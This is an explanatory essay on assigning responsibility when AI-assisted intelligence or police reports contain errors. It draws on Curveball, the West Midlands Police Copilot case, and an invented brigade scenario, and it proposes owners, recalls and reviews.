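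The agencies were much worse at correcting errors. The DIA had another source who seemed to confirm Curveball's story. It declared this second source a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report on the mobile facilities, and analysts used that report in the October estimate. The CIA recalled Curveball's own reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

Few people faced consequences. Tenet resigned in 2004, citing his family, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. Two Army analysts had supported the mistaken claim that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for its nuclear programme. In 2005 the Washington Post reported that they had received performance awards in each of the previous three years. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence, and neither inquiry set out to compensate anyone.

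### Tracing an error by the brigade team

Suppose the brigade team again counts the informant's reports to the CIA and to an ally as two sources, so its assessment calls a move to the border "very likely" instead of "likely". The president publicly warns the hostile government that he knows what it is planning. But the brigade is on its spring exercise, and its commander now suspects a leak and arrests the informant.

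In this invented case, six people or organisations could have done something differently.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collector (the informant's handler) | He suspected that the informant also talked to the ally | Recorded the suspicion in the source descriptor |
| Model supplier | In tests, its model often treated repeated claims as independent | Told the agency about the test results |
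| System owner | Analysts had reported two similar errors | Added software to compare sources, or paused the team |
| Supervising analyst | The two reports used nearly the same words | Warned readers that they might share a source |
| Reviewing manager | The analyst had six hours to deal with 31 reports | Extended the deadline or released a more cautious version |
| Agency head | The agency had doubled its agents without adding reviewers | Hired reviewers or limited the number of products |

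The system owner had the best chance to prevent the error, because one fix would have protected every team that used the software. But the analyst had the clearest warning about this assessment. The ally might have taken two days to answer a question about its source, but the analyst could have added a sentence of caution in a minute. It would be fair to hold her responsible for omitting that sentence, but not for the unfixed software. If the agency asks only who approved the text, it will look no further than the analyst and her manager, and the next team may also count an informant twice.

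ICD 505's clause covers everyone in the table except the supplier. The supplier also knew the least about this case, since it had probably never seen the reports. It was at fault for not disclosing a general weakness that the agency could have planned for.

It is also hard to show how much harm the error did. The president might have issued the same warning even if the assessment had said "likely". That doubt could affect the penalty, but it is no reason to delay issuing a correction or trying to get the informant's family to safety.

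The informant would get little help from American courts. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that people who claim to have spied for the United States can't sue it for breaking a promise to support them. People whom an agency wrongly suspects have fared little better. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, spent months in CIA detention in 2004 because of mistaken identity, and American courts dismissed his lawsuit to protect state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights awarded him €60,000, but Macedonia had to pay because its officers had handed him to the CIA.

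### The football match that never took place

The best-documented real case involving AI comes from a British police force. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police recommended keeping the visiting fans away, and a safety advisory group convened by the city council agreed. The force's report to the group cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. An employee had got the false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

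Two official accounts establish the sequence of events. One is a letter by the chief inspector of constabulary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), and the other is a report by members of Parliament, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Police brief the advisory group orally, without mentioning the false match |
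| 10 October | A commander writes to the group with false claims about Maccabi fans in Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group decides to bar the fans |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, with a police report that includes the false match |
| 1 December | Chief Constable Craig Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping", not AI |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
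| 12 January | He writes to the MPs that it came from Copilot |
| 14 January | Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the police report |

The false match can't have caused the original ban, because police gave it to the group eight days later. Other claims from Copilot may have contributed, since some were in the letter of 10 October. Cooke thought commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

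People also made mistakes. The force claimed that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 police officers in Amsterdam when Maccabi played there in 2024. Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the force about a different match, in Paris. The force also claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the official Dutch reports, which the force had reviewed, the person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which may be why nobody checked the claim against reports the force already had.

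The force also bypassed its own safeguards. Some material in the written report never went through its intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing it. The force had not authorised AI and was still considering whether to allow it, according to a Commons debate in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*. Copilot therefore had no approved owner responsible for warning people about its errors.

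Several bodies could hold one another responsible. The Home Secretary told the Commons that the council had made the decision on the advisory group's advice, and that the group had acted on a police recommendation (Hansard, 2026). The region's elected police commissioner, Simon Foster, told MPs that "accountability and liability" rested with the group. The Home Affairs Committee found that the police had been the main driver of the ban and that the group had not challenged them enough. An intelligence agency could make Foster's argument too, since it informs policymakers' decisions but does not make them, though the argument is weak if they have no other source of information.

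The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. Others in the force knew by then. MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, and they criticised him for not finding out.

Guildford retired on 16 January. Foster had the power to dismiss him but did not, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. Wood (2026) reported in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* that Guildford left with almost £60,000.

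The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), the misconduct watchdog for England and Wales, opened an investigation three days after Guildford retired. In August it notified five people that they were under investigation: Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure that anyone checked the report properly. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow.

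The harm has been harder to repair. The fans missed the match, and the force's acting chief constable apologised to members of the local Jewish community, whom police had failed to consult before recommending the ban. In August, Jewish leaders were still warning that the scandal must not be repeated (Prinsley, 2026, *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders*).

The case involved police, a football match and a single AI assistant, so it provides little evidence of how often a team of agents would make such errors. An employee used an unapproved tool, the text skipped the specialists who should have checked it, and the head of the organisation defended it without knowing its origin. The same failures could still happen in an intelligence agency, where outsiders would find them much harder to discover because few of them can look up an intercept the way anyone could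 look up Maccabi's past matches.

### Errors in national agencies

No national intelligence agency appears to have published an inquiry into a finished product that was wrong because of AI. The closest public case is the false report about a Chinese ship that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN revealed it in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

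Officials stopped the boarding in time, but the public doesn't know who approved the report, whether the military recalled every copy, or whether anyone faced a penalty. Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to CNN, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. That is plausible, but without details outsiders can't tell whether those errors reached a policymaker.

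CNN's sources also emphasized different causes. Several said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Other officials described pressure to produce intelligence faster. An agency will discipline or retrain its analysts if it accepts the first explanation, but will have to change their deadlines if it accepts the second.

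### Blaming a supervisor who had little control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, and in Elish's comparison the human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

An analyst who supervises 20 agents could easily end up in this position. In the earlier example, she had time to check only 48 of the day's 160 findings, and about six of the eight errors got through. On average, 5.6 of those were in findings she did not open, and about 0.5 were errors she checked and missed. If the agency punished her for all six, it would mostly be punishing her for its own decision to give her 20 agents.

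Staff may not know which uses of AI their employer allows. In October the IOPC, the police watchdog, warned that British police staff could face dismissal for using AI in ways they did not realise were forbidden. It urged chiefs to write clear policies and train people to apply them in their daily work. At the time, it was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI.

The opposing argument is that shared responsibility makes people careless. An analyst who knows that the supplier, the system owner and her manager will share the blame has less reason to open one more citation. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gives this some support. In a simulated flight task, people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. But accountability can only make the analyst use the time she has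 more carefully, and it would not give her another 19 hours to check the remaining 112 findings.

West Midlands Police had time to check the match, which would have taken a few minutes, and fear of a penalty might well have prompted someone to do it. The argument for holding one person fully responsible is therefore strong where checking is quick and that person has the authority to stop the text from going out, and much weaker where neither is true.

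An agency can use both arguments if it separates the duty to explain an assessment from the penalties for getting it wrong. One named analyst should have to explain each assessment and start a correction if it is wrong, so that a policymaker with doubts knows whom to call. Penalties should depend on what each person knew and could have changed. The agency should write down in advance how many findings it expects the analyst to check, and if her manager gives her more, he should be responsible for the ones she doesn't have time to check.

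### Owners, recalls and reviews

In an agency with hundreds of AI projects, the chief AI officer can't follow every fault, so each system also needs a named owner who receives analysts' complaints and can pause the system. Naming an owner doesn't ensure that the person can do the job. Inspectors examining British police use of facial recognition to search stored photographs found that seven forces had no auditor for the searches and that two auditors could not open the police database. Another 22 forces submitted an incomplete return or none, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action.

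Owners also can't oversee tools that people use without permission. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). But the force had not authorised Copilot before the ban, so the ban may do less than giving staff a good approved tool and having somebody track its errors.

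An agency issues a recall notice after an error has gone out in a product. Suppose five assessments rely on a false report, and four later papers rely on each of those assessments, so that the error reaches 25 products. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of being on record, a recall will find about 17 products and miss about eight. The agency also has to remove the false report from the collections that agents search, or an agent may retrieve it and use it in a new draft.

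Corrections can fail because they are stored in the wrong place. An American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 civilians. Years earlier, an analyst had noted in a digital tool that the former naval building was now a school, but nobody had connected the tool to the main target database, according to Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. The account does not establish that AI caused the mistake, but it shows why an agency should test whether a correction reaches every system that used the original claim.

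The notice should also describe the error. For the brigade, it could read: "We judged a move very likely. We now judge it likely, because two reports we treated as independent may share a source." If that would endanger the informant, the agency could say only that it has less corroboration than it thought. The CIA's announcement about its 19 withdrawn or revised products was too vague for outsiders to tell whether the agency was correcting errors or removing unwelcome analysis.

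An after-action review looks for the causes of an error so that the agency can prevent the next one. It works better if people can speak without expecting punishment. American pilots can report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. In the West Midlands case, an interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that Copilot had invented the match, while the chief constable was denying that the force used AI. The interviewee may have found it easier to speak because Cooke was inspecting the force, not investigating anyone's conduct. But the IOPC later asked his inspectorate for more evidence, and police staff who noticed that may be less open next time.

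Agencies should also review near misses and some assessments that turned out to be right. If reviewers study only failures, they may blame a rushed deadline without noticing that successful assessments were just as rushed.

These reviews need information that suppliers hold, such as whether other customers have reported the same fault. ICD 505 calls for procedures to share information within government when a contractor's AI shows safety or security risks, but it doesn't require the contractor to report them. Contracts may soon do so, since Crowell & Moring expect agencies to turn the June memorandum's principles, including accountability, into contract requirements. A useful clause would require the supplier to report known faults within days, preserve old versions of its models, and provide cleared staff to help investigators. Making the supplier pay for every wrong assessment would be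 less reasonable, because it doesn't choose the agents' tools or see the intelligence.

The most direct way to prevent harm is to limit what an agency may send out without review. Police Professional reported that British inspectors recommended guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and always have a person verify what it generates. Applied strictly to intelligence, that rule could delay thousands of routine truck counts. An agency could let software release those counts and require a named person to open the sources behind every key judgment.

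An urgent warning may not be able to wait for an analyst's review. If a brigade seems about to fire, the agency should send the warning to the few people who can act on it, mark it as unreviewed, and withdraw it automatically after a few hours unless an analyst confirms it. Some of these warnings will be false, and recipients will need to know how often that happens.
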